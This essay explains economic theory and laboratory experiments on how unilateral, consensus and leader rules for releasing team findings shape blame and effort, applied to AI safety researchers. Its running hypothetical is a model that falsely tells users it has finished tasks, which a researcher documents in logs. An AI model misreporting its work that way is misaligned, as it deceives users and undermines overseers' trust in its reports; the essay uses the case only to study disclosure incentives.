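# Unilateral and consensus rules for releasing AI safety findings, and their effect on researchers' effort to find problems

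## The question and the decision rules

AI companies employ people to look for faults in their systems, such as a model that misleads its users or a safeguard that a patient user can get around. These people hope to produce safety findings, which are checkable evidence that an AI system, or the way people test or guard it, has a problem. They often work in teams, whose members do not always agree on whether to tell outsiders what they have found. In *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, the economists Onuchic and Ramos (2023) developed a theory of such disagreements. They had start-up founders, product developers and congressional committees in mind, not AI companies, but the theory is general. Its central claim is that a team's rule for deciding what to publish affects whom outsiders blame when the team publishes nothing, and that this blame affects how hard the members work beforehand.

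A team at an AI company might have two members, a safety researcher and the developer who trained the company's newest model. Suppose the researcher discovers that the model deceives users who ask whether it has finished a task. The researcher has logs of it repeatedly answering yes when it has not. Publishing the finding would raise the researcher's standing but lower the developer's, because future employers would learn who had trained a model that lies.

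A finding comes out if the researcher can release it alone, but it probably stays inside the company if the developer has a veto. The release rule may also affect how hard the researcher looks for problems in the first place. Looking for deception is slow work, and outsiders cannot tell how hard the researcher is searching. Letting anyone publish would seem to encourage the search, because a researcher who expects the developer to bury the results has less reason to look, but Onuchic and Ramos show that this is true only for some kinds of teamwork.

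### Three decision rules

A decision rule takes the members' recommendations and turns them into the team's choice to disclose or conceal. Ala Avoyan and Onuchic, who later took the theory into the laboratory, give the plainest account of the three rules that matter most here. Avoyan and Onuchic, in *How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?*, define them for a group of two, and they extend easily to larger teams:

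- Under the unilateral rule, the team discloses the finding if at least one member wants it disclosed.
- Under the consensus rule, the team discloses only if every member agrees, so each member has a veto.
- Under the leader rule, one member's recommendation settles the matter and the others' recommendations have no effect.

When the researcher and the developer agree, all three rules lead to the same result. When they disagree, as they do over the deceptive model, the unilateral rule leads to publication and the consensus rule does not. Under the leader rule, the result depends on which of them is the leader.

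Committees of the United States Senate have used similar rules, and Onuchic and Ramos quote several from 2017–18. The Select Committee on Ethics let either its chairman or its vice-chairman decide on the release of reports, which is close to a unilateral rule for two people. The Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation allowed broadcasts of its hearings only when the chairman and the ranking minority member both authorised them, so each had a veto. The Special Committee on Aging printed its findings with majority approval, a rule between unilateral and consensus. Most teams have no such explicit rule, so Onuchic and Ramos treat the rule as a summary of whatever happens before a team speaks, including argument, habit and corporate culture.

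Avoyan and Onuchic assume that outsiders know the rule. This matters because what outsiders infer depends on who had the power to shape the outcome. Their example is an economics department that ranks its students for employers. Suppose the macroeconomists dominate the department. If a macroeconomics student ranks first, employers discount the ranking a little, since the student may owe the place to the professors' influence. If a theory student ranks first, employers are impressed, because the theorists had so little power to push anyone. Similarly, what outsiders conclude about a researcher from a company's silence depends on whether they know that the researcher could have published alone or that the developer had a veto.

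### What the members care about, and what outsiders can check

The outsider in these stories is called the observer, meaning the person or group whose opinion of a team member matters to that member. The developer's observer may be a future employer, while the researcher's may be other researchers, a regulator or the public. A member's outcome value is what disclosing the team's result would be worth to that member, so one finding has two outcome values in a team of two. On a scale from 1 to 5, disclosing the logs of the deceptive model might be worth 5 to the researcher and 1 to the developer.

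The result of a search could instead embarrass the researcher and clear the developer. For example, the researcher might find that a test they had designed earlier raised false alarms about a sound model. This is also a safety finding, because it exposes a fault in the testing. The members decide how much effort to put in before either knows which kind of result is coming.

Onuchic and Ramos illustrate the conflict with a team of engineers and marketers whose new product is technically impressive but badly packaged. Launching it would be a success for the engineers but an embarrassment for the marketers. If the team delays the launch, a sceptical observer sees the delay as a failure, and how much they blame each member depends on who they think is responsible for the delay. The case of the deceptive model is nearly the same, with the researcher in place of the engineers and the developer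 in place of the marketers.

Economists usually attribute the members' strong interest in an outsider's opinion to career concerns, meaning that people work to influence what others infer about their ability. No contract can reward a researcher for an extra month of honest searching if nobody can observe how honest the searching was. But outsiders see the results and infer talent from them, so the researcher has a motive to search even without a bonus. The literature on this motive follows the work of Bengt Holmström. Onuchic and Ramos (2024), in slides also titled *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, include the motive by defining a member's outcome value as the observer's estimate of that member's ability, given what the team has disclosed.

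The theory in Onuchic and Ramos's 2023 paper can also describe members who care about policy rather than their careers. In this interpretation, the evidence bears on a policy decision, and members prefer different policies. One example is a researcher who wants regulators to act on deceptive models and does not mind who gets the credit.

Under either reading, the evidence must be verifiable, meaning that its holder can show it or hide it but cannot fake it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, introduced this assumption with a salesman who may report or conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie or because the law forbids false advertising. Logs that an outsider can reproduce by putting the same requests to the same model meet the condition fairly well, unlike a researcher's bare remark that the model "seems dishonest".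 Onuchic and Ramos simplify further by letting the team either reveal its result completely or conceal it completely, which rules out a vague press release.

### Why one person alone cannot stay silent

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when one person, rather than a team, holds verifiable evidence and decides whether to show it, almost all of it comes out, including most of the bad news. Economists call this unravelling, because suspicion of silence forces one piece of evidence after another into the open.

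Suppose a researcher working alone has just finished a search. The result is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to the researcher's reputation, each with equal probability. The observer knows that the researcher has a result but not its value. If the researcher shows it, the observer's opinion equals its value. If the researcher stays silent, the observer's sensible guess is the average of all the results that a researcher would keep quiet about. At first, the observer has no reason to read anything into silence, so the guess is the average of all five values, which is 3.

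| Results that stay hidden | How the observer reads silence | Results that would now do better in the open |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

If the observer initially reads silence as a 3, researchers with a 4 or a 5 do better by disclosing their results, while those with a 3 do equally well either way. Once the 4s and 5s are disclosed, the observer knows that a silent researcher has a 1, a 2 or a 3, and assumes the average, 2. Researchers with a 3 then disclose too. This lowers the average among the silent to 1.5, so those with a 2 also disclose. Only those with a 1 stay silent, which gains them nothing because the observer can infer their result.

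The argument does not depend on the particular numbers. In any silent group whose values differ, the average is below the best value, so whoever holds the best result gains by disclosing it. The process can stop only when one value is left. A researcher and an observer who both think this through go straight to the last row without playing out the rounds. Milgrom's buyer does this by adopting what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assuming that a seller withholds information only when it is very unfavourable. The seller's best reply is to disclose everything.

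Real people are less suspicious than this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a game of this type. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, though repeated feedback helped. Avoyan and Onuchic report that in the version with feedback, where the secret number averaged 3 and could be as low as 1, receivers who saw nothing guessed about 1.9, which is roughly as far as the second row of the table. So unravelling does occur, but even in a simple game with practice it is weaker than the theory predicts.

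The argument also assumes the observer knows that the researcher has evidence. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence can persist if the observer is unsure of this, because a researcher with nothing to report then looks the same as one hiding bad news. A team creates a different kind of doubt. Even when everyone knows that the team has a result, silence under the consensus rule may mean that the developer vetoed a finding worth 5 to the researcher. The observer can no longer assume that the silence hides bad news about the researcher in particular, and the theory of teams starts from this uncertainty.

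### Releasing more, finding more, doing more good

Which rule is best depends on the goal. A company or a regulator might want a team to release more of its findings, to produce more findings, or to do more good overall, and these aims can conflict.

If the only aim is to release what a team already has, the unilateral rule is hard to improve on, because a single member in favour is enough. But a team that finds ten problems a year and publishes them all informs the public of fewer problems than a team that finds thirty and publishes half. The second team may well have the more restrictive rule, if that rule makes its members work harder. Onuchic and Ramos state that they choose rules for their effect on effort, and they contrast this with Francesco Squintani's study of how to arrange a network of experts so that as much information as possible reaches a decision maker.

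More effort is not always better. Onuchic and Ramos rank rules by how costly effort can be before some member prefers to shirk. They mention another possible standard, efficient effort, which would consider whether the work is worth its cost. A researcher who spends half a year on a trivial flaw to impress future employers counts as a success by their main standard. So does one who uncovers a weakness that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it, although publishing it may do more harm than good.

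The theory's results on effort therefore concern the production of findings. In the theory, effort makes it more likely that members get results they value more. It leads to more safety findings, however, only where finding problems makes the outcome more valuable to someone, as it does for the researcher with the logs.

If effort mainly raises the outcome value of the person who makes it, the unilateral rule is predicted to give the strongest incentive to work. If effort mainly raises colleagues' outcome values, the consensus rule should give a stronger incentive than any rule that lets some member release the result alone, including the leader rule.

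The prediction about colleagues is the surprising part. The reasoning is roughly that people who need their colleagues' consent to publish benefit from producing something those colleagues will want to publish. In their slides, Onuchic and Ramos use the prediction to recommend giving members the right to disclose when one member's work does little for the others, and the right to veto when it does a lot for them. Both recommendations assume that effort never makes a colleague's results worse. A researcher who catches the developer's model lying does make the developer's results worse, so it is not obvious that either recommendation applies to the two of them.

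## How the rule determines what is disclosed and who is blamed

Before they turn to effort, Onuchic and Ramos study the simpler case in which a team already has its result and only has to decide whether to disclose it.

### The model

A team has n members, and its result has an outcome value for each of them. The outcome vector, v = (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ), lists these values. If the researcher is member 1 and the developer is member 2, the logs of the deceptive model have the outcome vector (5, 1). The vector is drawn at random from a probability distribution p, which the members and the observer all know. The members then see the vector, but the observer sees it only if the team discloses it.

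Onuchic and Ramos assume that every combination of the members' possible values has a nonzero probability. A team whose values run from 1 to 5 may therefore get a result that is good for both members, (5, 5), bad for both, (1, 1), or good for one and bad for the other.

Each member recommends disclosure or concealment. Let S be the set of members who recommend disclosure. The decision rule D assigns to each possible set S a probability D(S) that the team discloses. For a team of two, the whole rule comes down to two numbers, which are the chances of disclosure when only the researcher or only the developer is in favour:

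| Rule | Only the researcher is in favour | Only the developer is in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 1 | 1 |
| Consensus | 0 | 0 |
| Leader (researcher) | 1 | 0 |
| Leader (developer) | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss when they disagree | ½ | ½ |

Numbers between 0 and 1 can represent informal arrangements. If the two usually argue until one gives in, and the researcher wins seven arguments out of ten, the numbers are 0.7 and 0.3.

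The rule must respect unanimity, so the team discloses if everyone is in favour and conceals if nobody is. It must also be monotone, meaning an extra supporter never makes disclosure less likely. Letting a company lawyer block a finding that the whole team wants to publish would violate unanimity, unless the lawyer is modelled as a member of the team.

If the team discloses, each member receives their own outcome value. If it stays silent, each member receives the no-disclosure belief about them, bᵢ, which is the observer's estimate of vᵢ given the silence. Let d(v) be the probability that the team discloses the result v, given how its members vote and what the rule is. Then

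bᵢ = [ Σ vᵢ (1 − d(v)) p(v) ] ÷ [ Σ (1 − d(v)) p(v) ],

where both sums run over all possible outcome vectors. This is a weighted average of member i's values. The weight on each result is the probability that it occurs and the team conceals it.

Onuchic and Ramos measure blame by bᵢ, the observer's estimate for member i, with a lower estimate meaning more blame. The observer makes a separate estimate for each member and may think the worst of everybody or of nobody, so members do not divide a fixed amount of blame among themselves.

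### Why members vote as if they were decisive

In equilibrium, the members vote in their own interest given how the observer interprets silence, and the observer interprets silence correctly given how the members vote. Onuchic and Ramos also require members to vote as if their own recommendation decided the outcome. Member i then recommends disclosure if vᵢ is above bᵢ and concealment if it is below.

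The model requires people to vote as if their votes were decisive, which rules out some absurd equilibria. Without this requirement, a researcher and a developer under the consensus rule could both oppose every disclosure, and neither could change the outcome by switching, because the other's veto would still stand. They would withhold even a result worth 5 to each of them, although both would like it published.

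The observer in the model sees only what the team does, not how each member voted, so members gain nothing by voting for show. If votes were visible, a developer could support publication to look honest while counting on someone else to block it, which would make the requirement less convincing.

### Why a veto keeps results hidden

When one person holds the evidence, the observer's suspicion leads that person to disclose nearly all of it. The same process starts in a team under the consensus rule, but it stops early. Suppose the researcher's value and the developer's value are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. There are then 25 equally likely results. As before, the observer starts by inferring nothing from silence.

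| Values that each member wants to hide | Results that stay hidden, out of 25 | Observer's estimate of each member after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 25 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 21 | 2.71 |
| 1, 2 | 16 | 2.44 |

If the observer reads silence as a 3, members with a 4 or a 5 want to publish. Only four results have a 4 or a 5 for both members, so the other 21 stay hidden, and each member's average value among those is 2.71. Members with a 3 now want to publish too, because 3 is above that average. This leaves 16 results hidden and lowers the average to 2.44. The process ends there, since a member with a 2 is better off with the observer's estimate of 2.44. A researcher working alone would have to keep disclosing until only the 1s were left.

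The average stays up because some of the hidden results are good. In six of the 16 hidden cases, the result is worth 3, 4 or 5 to the researcher and only the developer objects. The logs of the deceptive model, worth 5 to the researcher and 1 to the developer, are one example. The observer cannot rule such cases out, so the researcher gets some benefit of the doubt. The developer does too, because the researcher sometimes vetoes results that are good for the developer.

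Onuchic and Ramos prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1, which distinguishes members who can disclose alone from those who cannot.

In every equilibrium that keeps some results hidden, the observer assumes the worst about any member who can disclose alone. Colleagues cannot stop that member from publishing, so unravelling proceeds as it would with only one person.

There is an equilibrium in which the observer, after silence, thinks better than the worst case of every member who cannot disclose alone. Everyone is content to hide their own worst value. If the researcher's colleagues all have their worst values, the researcher's support may not be enough to get the result published, even if it is worth 5 to the researcher. Silence therefore sometimes conceals good news about the researcher, and the observer has to allow for that.

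The leader rule shows both effects in one team. If the researcher leads and the team says nothing, the observer concludes that the result was worth 1 to the researcher. The developer had no say in the decision, so if the two values are independent, the observer learns nothing from the silence about the result's value to the developer and keeps that estimate at 3.

Under the unilateral rule, any member can disclose alone, so if nobody did, the observer would assume the worst about all of them. Any member with a better value than the worst therefore discloses. The team can be silent only when the result is the worst possible one for every member, and the observer can infer this from the silence, so full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome. Onuchic and Ramos point out that earlier economic models of several senders competing for one receiver's attention correspond to this rule, because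 each sender can speak without anyone's permission.

In the team model, the consensus rule still allows disclosure of findings that are good enough for every member. The result is harsher in Squintani's study of expert networks, where each intermediary in a chain can stop information from going further. Communication there breaks down unless all the intermediaries are biased in the same direction relative to the decision maker.

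### How much a veto hides

The example has an exact solution if the two members' values are again independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the consensus rule, each member supports disclosure if their value is above a threshold t, which must equal the observer's estimate after silence.

The team can be silent for two reasons that matter to the estimate of the researcher:

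- With probability t, the researcher's value is below t. Its average is then t/2.
- With probability t(1 − t), the researcher's value is above t but the developer's is below it, so the developer vetoes. The researcher's average value is then (1 + t)/2.

The observer's estimate is the average over both cases, weighted by their probabilities:

t = [ t × t/2 + t(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2 ] ÷ [ t + t(1 − t) ].

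Cancelling t from the top and bottom of the fraction and multiplying out gives

t² − 3t + 1 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is t = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The team publishes only if both values are above t, which happens with probability (1 − t)². The equation can be rearranged as (1 − t)² = t, so the team publishes only about 38% of its results.

Under the unilateral rule, the team is silent only if both values are below t, the observer's estimate. Values below t average t/2, so t must equal t/2. This holds only when t = 0, so the team discloses everything.

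If the quality of results is held fixed, the veto does not change anyone's average reputation. Under the consensus rule, the researcher's published results have an average value of about 0.69, and the observer's estimate after silence is 0.38. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 0.5, the same as under the unilateral rule. An observer who interprets silence correctly is not wrong on average, so members' gains from hiding bad results are offset by their losses when their good results stay hidden too. The choice of rule does affect what the observer learns and how widely members' reputations vary.

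### When full disclosure is credible

Theorem 1 also shows that a full-disclosure equilibrium exists under every rule, including the consensus rule. Suppose the observer would respond to any silence by assuming the worst about every member. Nobody can then gain from silence, so everyone recommends disclosure and the team publishes everything. Since the team is never silent, the observer's suspicion is never tested. In the calculation above, this equilibrium is the solution t = 0, which cancelling t removes.

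A reasonable observer would probably not be so suspicious of a team whose members have vetoes. Onuchic and Ramos therefore ask whether the observer's beliefs about a silent team could follow from some way the members might have voted. Each member's vote must depend only on that member's own value, but it need not be in the member's interest. Under the team's actual rule, the votes must produce silence at least some of the time, and the formula for bᵢ must then yield the observer's beliefs.

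Under the consensus rule, full disclosure depends on the observer believing the worst about both the researcher and the developer when the team is silent. The observer cannot consistently believe this, because only a veto can explain the silence. If the researcher vetoes results worth 1 to the researcher, the team is silent in those cases whatever the result is worth to the developer, so the silence is no reason to think the worst of the developer. If both members veto results worth 1 to themselves, nine of the 25 results stay hidden, and the average value of these to each member is about 2.1, which is above the lowest value of 1.

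Under the unilateral rule, a team stays silent only if both members object to disclosure. If each member objects only to disclosing a 1, a silent team's result must have been (1, 1).

By Theorem 2, the observer's beliefs can credibly support full disclosure if and only if disclosing a result does not require more consensus than concealing it. For rules that require the support of any k of the n members, Onuchic and Ramos find that full disclosure is credible if k is at most n/2, and that it is the only possible outcome if k = 1.

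In a team of ten that needs five supporters to publish, it takes six objectors to block a finding. Concealing a finding therefore takes more agreement than disclosing it, so full disclosure is credible. If publication needs six supporters, five objectors can block it, and full disclosure is no longer credible.

The n/2 cut-off is exact for teams with an even number of members. In a team with an odd number, the condition in Theorem 2 also allows a bare majority. A team of three that decides by majority needs two people to publish a finding and two to block it, so disclosure needs no more agreement than concealment.

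Under a rule between these extremes, such as one that requires five supporters on a team of ten, the team could publish everything or hide results that displease enough of its members. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the observer and the members expect of each other. Only the unilateral rule guarantees full disclosure regardless of those expectations.

### More power brings more blame

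Giving a member more power over disclosure makes the observer think worse of that member when the team is silent. Onuchic and Ramos prove this in their Proposition 1 for small changes to a rule, starting from an equilibrium in which no member is ever indifferent between disclosure and concealment.

Let D(S) be the probability that the team discloses when the members of set S support disclosure. For each S, divide the change in D(S) by the previous value of 1 − D(S), the probability that the team concealed the result despite their support. If this ratio is at least as large for every set that includes member i as for any set that leaves member i out, bᵢ falls or stays the same, so member i bears at least as much blame as before. If the ratio is no larger for every set that includes member i than for any set that leaves member i out, bᵢ rises or stays the same.

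One way to meet the condition is to make the rule more unilateral for everybody. In the example with values between 0 and 1, this means raising the chance of publication when only one of the two members is in favour:

| Chance of publication when one member is in favour | Observer's estimate of each member after silence | Share of results published |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (consensus rule) | 0.38 | 38% |
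| 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 1 (unilateral rule) | 0 | 100% |

Both members of a silent team receive more blame as the veto weakens, because the more easily either could have published alone, the more likely it is that the team had a result neither wanted to show.

Power can also shift from one member to the other. Suppose the researcher's support alone leads to publication half the time, while the developer's support alone never does. The observer's estimate after silence is then about 0.31 for the researcher and 0.41 for the developer, compared with 0.38 for both under the consensus rule. The researcher gains influence but also takes more of the blame when nothing is published. The developer can still block publication half the time when the researcher wants it, but takes less blame than before, because the observer knows that the researcher can now block the developer's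 good results more reliably than the developer can block the researcher's.

An AI company that lets its safety researchers publish without anyone else's approval therefore exposes them to more suspicion when they publish nothing. If outsiders know that a researcher's findings can be vetoed, they should at least partly excuse the researcher's silence.

### When members' interests coincide or conflict

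The rule makes no difference if the members' interests coincide completely. Suppose two safety researchers share the credit for a finding equally, so that the only possible results are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (5, 5). If they stay silent, the observer must form the same estimate of both, so each researcher compares the same value with the same estimate. Leaving ties aside, they always vote the same way. Rules that respect unanimity differ only in how they handle disagreement, so they all lead to the same decision. Onuchic and Ramos note in their Observation 1 that the team then discloses everything, as a single researcher would, because the observer would be suspicious of silence.

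If interests conflict completely, the rule matters a great deal. Suppose the researcher's and the developer's values always add up to 6, with five equally likely results: (5, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5). The observer's two estimates after silence must also add up to 6, so any result above the estimate for one member is below it for the other. Under the consensus rule, one member or the other therefore vetoes every result except possibly (3, 3). The observer learns almost nothing from the silence, still estimates each member's value at 3, and blames neither. Under the unilateral rule, one member or the other publishes every result, again except possibly (3, 3), so the observer always learns the result.

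Onuchic and Ramos exclude both extremes by assuming that every combination of values can occur, but real teams may come close to either. A group of only safety researchers, all named on the same paper, is close to the first. A group that needs the agreement of the people whose model it is testing may be closer to the second. In that group, a veto could suppress nearly every finding without making outsiders suspicious of anyone in particular.

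### Versions of the paper

Onuchic and Ramos posted the paper online in May 2023 and revised it several times. The May abstract contains the two main themes, that teams often disclose only some of their results and that this can improve their members' incentives to work. In the abstract of an August 2023 draft, they described how the observer assigns credit for a team's successes and blame for its failures. By December 2023, they mentioned only blame in the abstract, for results that the team does not disclose. This fits the December model, in which the observer understands a disclosed result perfectly and has to interpret only silence. The theorems described here come from the December version.

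The effort results stayed in the paper for at least another nine months. Onuchic (2024), a curriculum vitae from September 2024, still lists the paper as *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, and the abstract there ends with the procedures that best encourage effort.

In March 2025, Onuchic and Ramos (2025) retitled the paper *Disclosure by Groups* and presented the model as one of communication by a group whose members have conflicting interests. The new abstract describes which changes to a rule make a group more informative. It still links power to blame, since the receiver reads the group's messages less favourably for members with relatively more power. It does not mention effort, but the paper may still contain the effort results, which Onuchic and Ramos set out in full in the December 2023 version.

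The treatment of full disclosure also seems to have changed. In 2023, full disclosure was an equilibrium under every rule, and Theorem 2 addressed when it was credible. The 2025 abstract refers instead to sequential equilibria, which typically do not involve full disclosure. Sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept from David Kreps and Robert Wilson, limits what people may believe after an unexpected event. Onuchic and Ramos had modelled their 2023 credibility test on a related idea of Kreps and Wilson's, so the later paper appears to build a similar test into its definition of equilibrium.

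## A laboratory test of how silence is read

The theory's predictions about blame are well suited to a laboratory test because an experimenter can set the decision rule, tell everyone what it is and pay observers to estimate each member's outcome value. Avoyan and Onuchic ran such a test with 224 student participants at Indiana University in the spring of 2024. Members with more power over disclosure generally got more blame for silence, but the differences were much smaller than predicted.

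### The card game

In three of the four treatments, participants played in units of three, each with two group members, A and B, and an evaluator who took the part of the observer. In each round, a computer drew one card from each of two decks numbered 0 to 10. The first card was the outcome value for A and the second was the value for B. Each member saw only their own card and recommended for or against reporting the pair. If the group reported, the evaluator saw both cards. Otherwise, the evaluator saw neither but was reminded what the rule implied about who had opposed reporting. The evaluator then guessed both values, and everyone saw the cards and the guesses before the next round.

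The treatments differed in who controlled the decision:

- The unilateral and consensus treatments used those two rules exactly.
- In the leader treatment, the computer followed A's recommendation 99% of the time and B's the other 1%.
- In the individual treatment, one person with one card decided alone, and the evaluator made one guess.

Each participant played under only one rule, for two practice rounds and 30 real ones. They kept their roles, but the computer re-matched the units every round so that nobody could build a reputation or return a favour.

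Evaluators earned more for accurate guesses, and members earned more when the evaluator guessed high. For a card worth v and a guess of g, the payments in points were

evaluator: 110 − 20 × (0.34 × |v − g|)¹·⁴

member: 110 − 20 × (0.34 × (10 − g))¹·⁴

A member therefore earned 110 points if the evaluator guessed 10, about 68 for a guess of 5 and roughly nothing for a guess of 0. Evaluators in the group treatments were paid for one of their two guesses, which the computer chose at random. Ten points were worth a dollar, and participants earned $20 on average, including $8 for attending. An evaluator who saw a card earned the most by guessing its exact value, so members' pay depended on their true value after a report and on the evaluator's estimate after silence, as in the theory.

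Avoyan and Onuchic (2024), in *Disclosure in Groups*, registered the experiment with the American Economic Association the day before it began. Their hypotheses concerned only the order of the treatments, because earlier experiments had led them to expect less disclosure than the theory predicts. They expected evaluators to be:

- less suspicious of both members under the consensus rule than under the unilateral rule;
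- less suspicious of A under the consensus rule than when A was the leader;
- more suspicious of B under the consensus rule than when B had almost no power.

Three parallel hypotheses covered the members, who should recommend reporting more often when they expect more suspicion.

The results below come from the draft paper, which covers four of the eight sessions planned for each treatment in the study's registration. Avoyan and Onuchic say in the draft that they are gathering more data. The registry entry, last updated in August 2025, marks the study as completed but lists no data or later paper.

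### Predicted and measured suspicion

Avoyan and Onuchic measure suspicion with a number they call scepticism:

scepticism = (5 − guess after silence) ÷ 5.

A scepticism of 0 means that the evaluator treats silence as uninformative and assumes the card is a 5, the average. A scepticism of 1 means that the evaluator assumes the card is a 0.

| Rule and member | Predicted scepticism | Measured scepticism | Average guess after silence |
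|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, both members | 0.24 | 0.246 | 3.8 |
| Unilateral, both members | 1 | 0.328 | 3.4 |
| Leader rule, the leader | near 1 | 0.433 | 2.8 |
| Leader rule, the other member | near 0 | 0.209 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 1 | 0.444 | 2.8 |

The predictions assume that values can fall anywhere in a range. Repeating the calculation for eleven cards and a leader who prevails 99% of the time gives 0.27 under the consensus rule, 0.95 for the leader and 0.03 for the other member. The approximation therefore explains almost none of the gap between the predictions and the measurements.

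All three differences in evaluators' scepticism were in the predicted direction, and two were statistically significant in a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks. Scepticism was lower under the consensus rule than under the unilateral rule, and scepticism about A was lower under the consensus rule than when A was leader (p < 0.001 for both). (The draft's averages for the first test, 0.232 and 0.333, differ slightly from those in its main results.) Scepticism about B was 0.249 under the consensus rule, where B had a veto, and 0.209 under the leader rule, where B had almost no say, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.74). Scepticism about B was significantly lower under the leader rule than under the unilateral rule (p = 0.001).

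Each group treatment had only 20 evaluators, and each made many guesses. One person's guesses tend to be similar, so a test that treats them as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence. A questionnaire after the game helps because each participant answered it once. Avoyan and Onuchic asked everyone, including the group members, what they would guess after silence, and offered a $3 bonus for an answer that matched another participant's behaviour. Average scepticism for A was 0.268 under the consensus rule and 0.440 under the unilateral rule (p = 0.003), and it was 0.459 for the leader. The difference for B was again not statistically significant, although it was wider this time, at 0.256 with a veto and 0.134 without (p = 0.246).

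The close match under the consensus rule, 0.246 against a prediction of 0.24, is weaker evidence of evaluators' accuracy than it seems. The predictions range from 0 to 1, but the measured averages range only from about 0.2 to 0.45. Evaluators who guessed between 3 and 4 under every rule would look accurate under this one because the correct answer happens to lie in that range.

### Too much trust in silence

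The evaluators were far more generous than the observer in theory, who assumes the worst about anyone who could have disclosed alone and did not. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' single-sender game were also far more generous, with scepticism of about 0.55 on the same scale even with repeated feedback. Senders in that game predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected more generous guesses withheld more. Hiding bad news can therefore persist because the senders who do it correctly expect receivers to guess generously.

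Evaluators were even more trusting when two people shared the decision. Scepticism was 0.444 for an individual and 0.328 for members under the unilateral rule (p = 0.001), although the theory predicts 1 for both. Evaluators in the unilateral treatment saw an explicit reminder that both members had opposed reporting, which made each member as responsible for the silence as someone acting alone. Avoyan and Onuchic suggest that evaluators spread the blame across the group. The group members themselves did not do this in the questionnaire, where their scepticism was about 0.45 under the unilateral rule and 0.46 in the individual treatment.

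The evaluators' trust might have been reasonable if members were hiding many good cards, but they were not. In the last 20 rounds, at least 80% of the deciding members in every treatment roughly followed a cut-off, hiding cards up to some value and recommending the rest. Among these members, Avoyan and Onuchic estimate that

cut-off = 3.45 + 0.25 × (the member's own guess about a silent group).

By this estimate, a member who thought an evaluator should guess 3 would hide cards up to about 4. If both members of a group hide everything up to 4 under the unilateral rule, the hidden cards average 2. The evaluators guessed 3.4, so they were too trusting even of the people they were playing with. In theory, the cut-off should move one for one with the guess, but it moved only a quarter as much. Part of that shortfall may be noise, since a single answer after the game only roughly measures what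 someone believed while playing.

Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026), in *The Honesty Penalty*, found similar leniency in a game closer to a workplace. Two workers each did a short task and learned privately whether they had made a mistake, which they could then admit to a manager. The manager then chose between an ambitious project, which any mistake would ruin, and a safe one. In the second of two experiments, when the ambitious project failed and nobody had admitted a mistake, managers put the chance that a given worker was hiding one at 41%, below the true rate of 50%.

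Observers can also be too harsh. In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) had evaluators judge the ability of two-person committees that accepted or rejected a risky project. Evaluators who saw only the decision rated the members too low on average. Their ratings were fairly accurate when the members could also state how confident they were in the decision. This result does not contradict the card game, because the evaluators were judging a decision rather than a refusal to show evidence. It does suggest that judgements of a group depend on what else its members can say.

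How observers interpret silence also depends on what they already know. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal related to the sender's hidden information. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers interpreted silence more generously. An AI company with a good reputation for safety might likewise find it easier to keep a bad finding quiet.

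### Blame for members who had no say

Under the leader rule, the evaluator should have inferred almost nothing about B from silence, because A could not see B's card when deciding. The right guess was about 4.9, but the average guess was 4.0.

Avoyan and Onuchic call this social blame. They think evaluators treated the two members as a unit and their values as partly shared, even though the computer had drawn the cards separately. The effect was weaker in the questionnaire after the game, where evaluators' scepticism about B was only 0.089. Some of the blame during play may therefore have been a hasty reaction that evaluators corrected when they thought about the question directly.

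During play, B was blamed nearly as much without any real power as with a veto. If outsiders react to AI companies in the same way, a safety researcher whose manager decides what to publish may be excused less than the theory allows.

The theory also assumes that disclosing a result can harm a member only through what the result reveals. Sloof and colleagues found that the act of disclosing can affect who gets the blame. In their experiments, managers could deduct money from each worker's pay. In the first experiment, they deducted less from a team in total after an admitted mistake (€0.60) than after a failure with no admission (€0.84). But when only one worker admitted a mistake, that worker bore about 85% of the deduction, losing €0.54 on average. A worker who hid a mistake while a colleague admitted one lost an average of €0.09.

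Admitting a mistake rather than hiding it cost a worker an average of €0.18 more in deductions (p = 0.023). In the second experiment, which allowed much larger deductions, the extra cost was €0.17 but was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.774). Workers hid 34% of their mistakes in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although admitting one usually led the manager to choose the safe project and so raised everyone's earnings. Each worker could speak without the other's permission, much as under a unilateral rule, but that freedom does not guarantee disclosure if each person would rather the other spoke first.

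### What weaker suspicion means for the rules

In theory, moving from the consensus rule to the unilateral rule raises scepticism by 0.76. It rose by 0.08 in the card game and by 0.17 in the questionnaire. A unilateral right exposes its holders to more suspicion than a veto does, but to much less than full disclosure would require in theory.

The unilateral rule should still release more findings. If evaluators guess 3.4 after silence, members gain by hiding cards from 0 to 3. Under the unilateral rule, the group stays silent only when both members hold such cards, which happens in 16 of the 121 possible pairs, or 13%. Under the consensus rule, where the average guess is 3.8, members gain by hiding the same cards, but one low card is enough to block the report. The group therefore hides 72 of the 121 pairs, or 60%.

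The evidence that blame changes what members do is weaker. Among participants with a clear cut-off, more than half of the leaders hid only cards of 4 or lower, while nearly half of the members under the consensus rule had a cut-off of 5. Leaders were also significantly more likely to recommend reporting a 4. Both results fit the prediction that people who expect more suspicion hide less, but Avoyan and Onuchic consider the comparison between the unilateral and consensus rules inconclusive.

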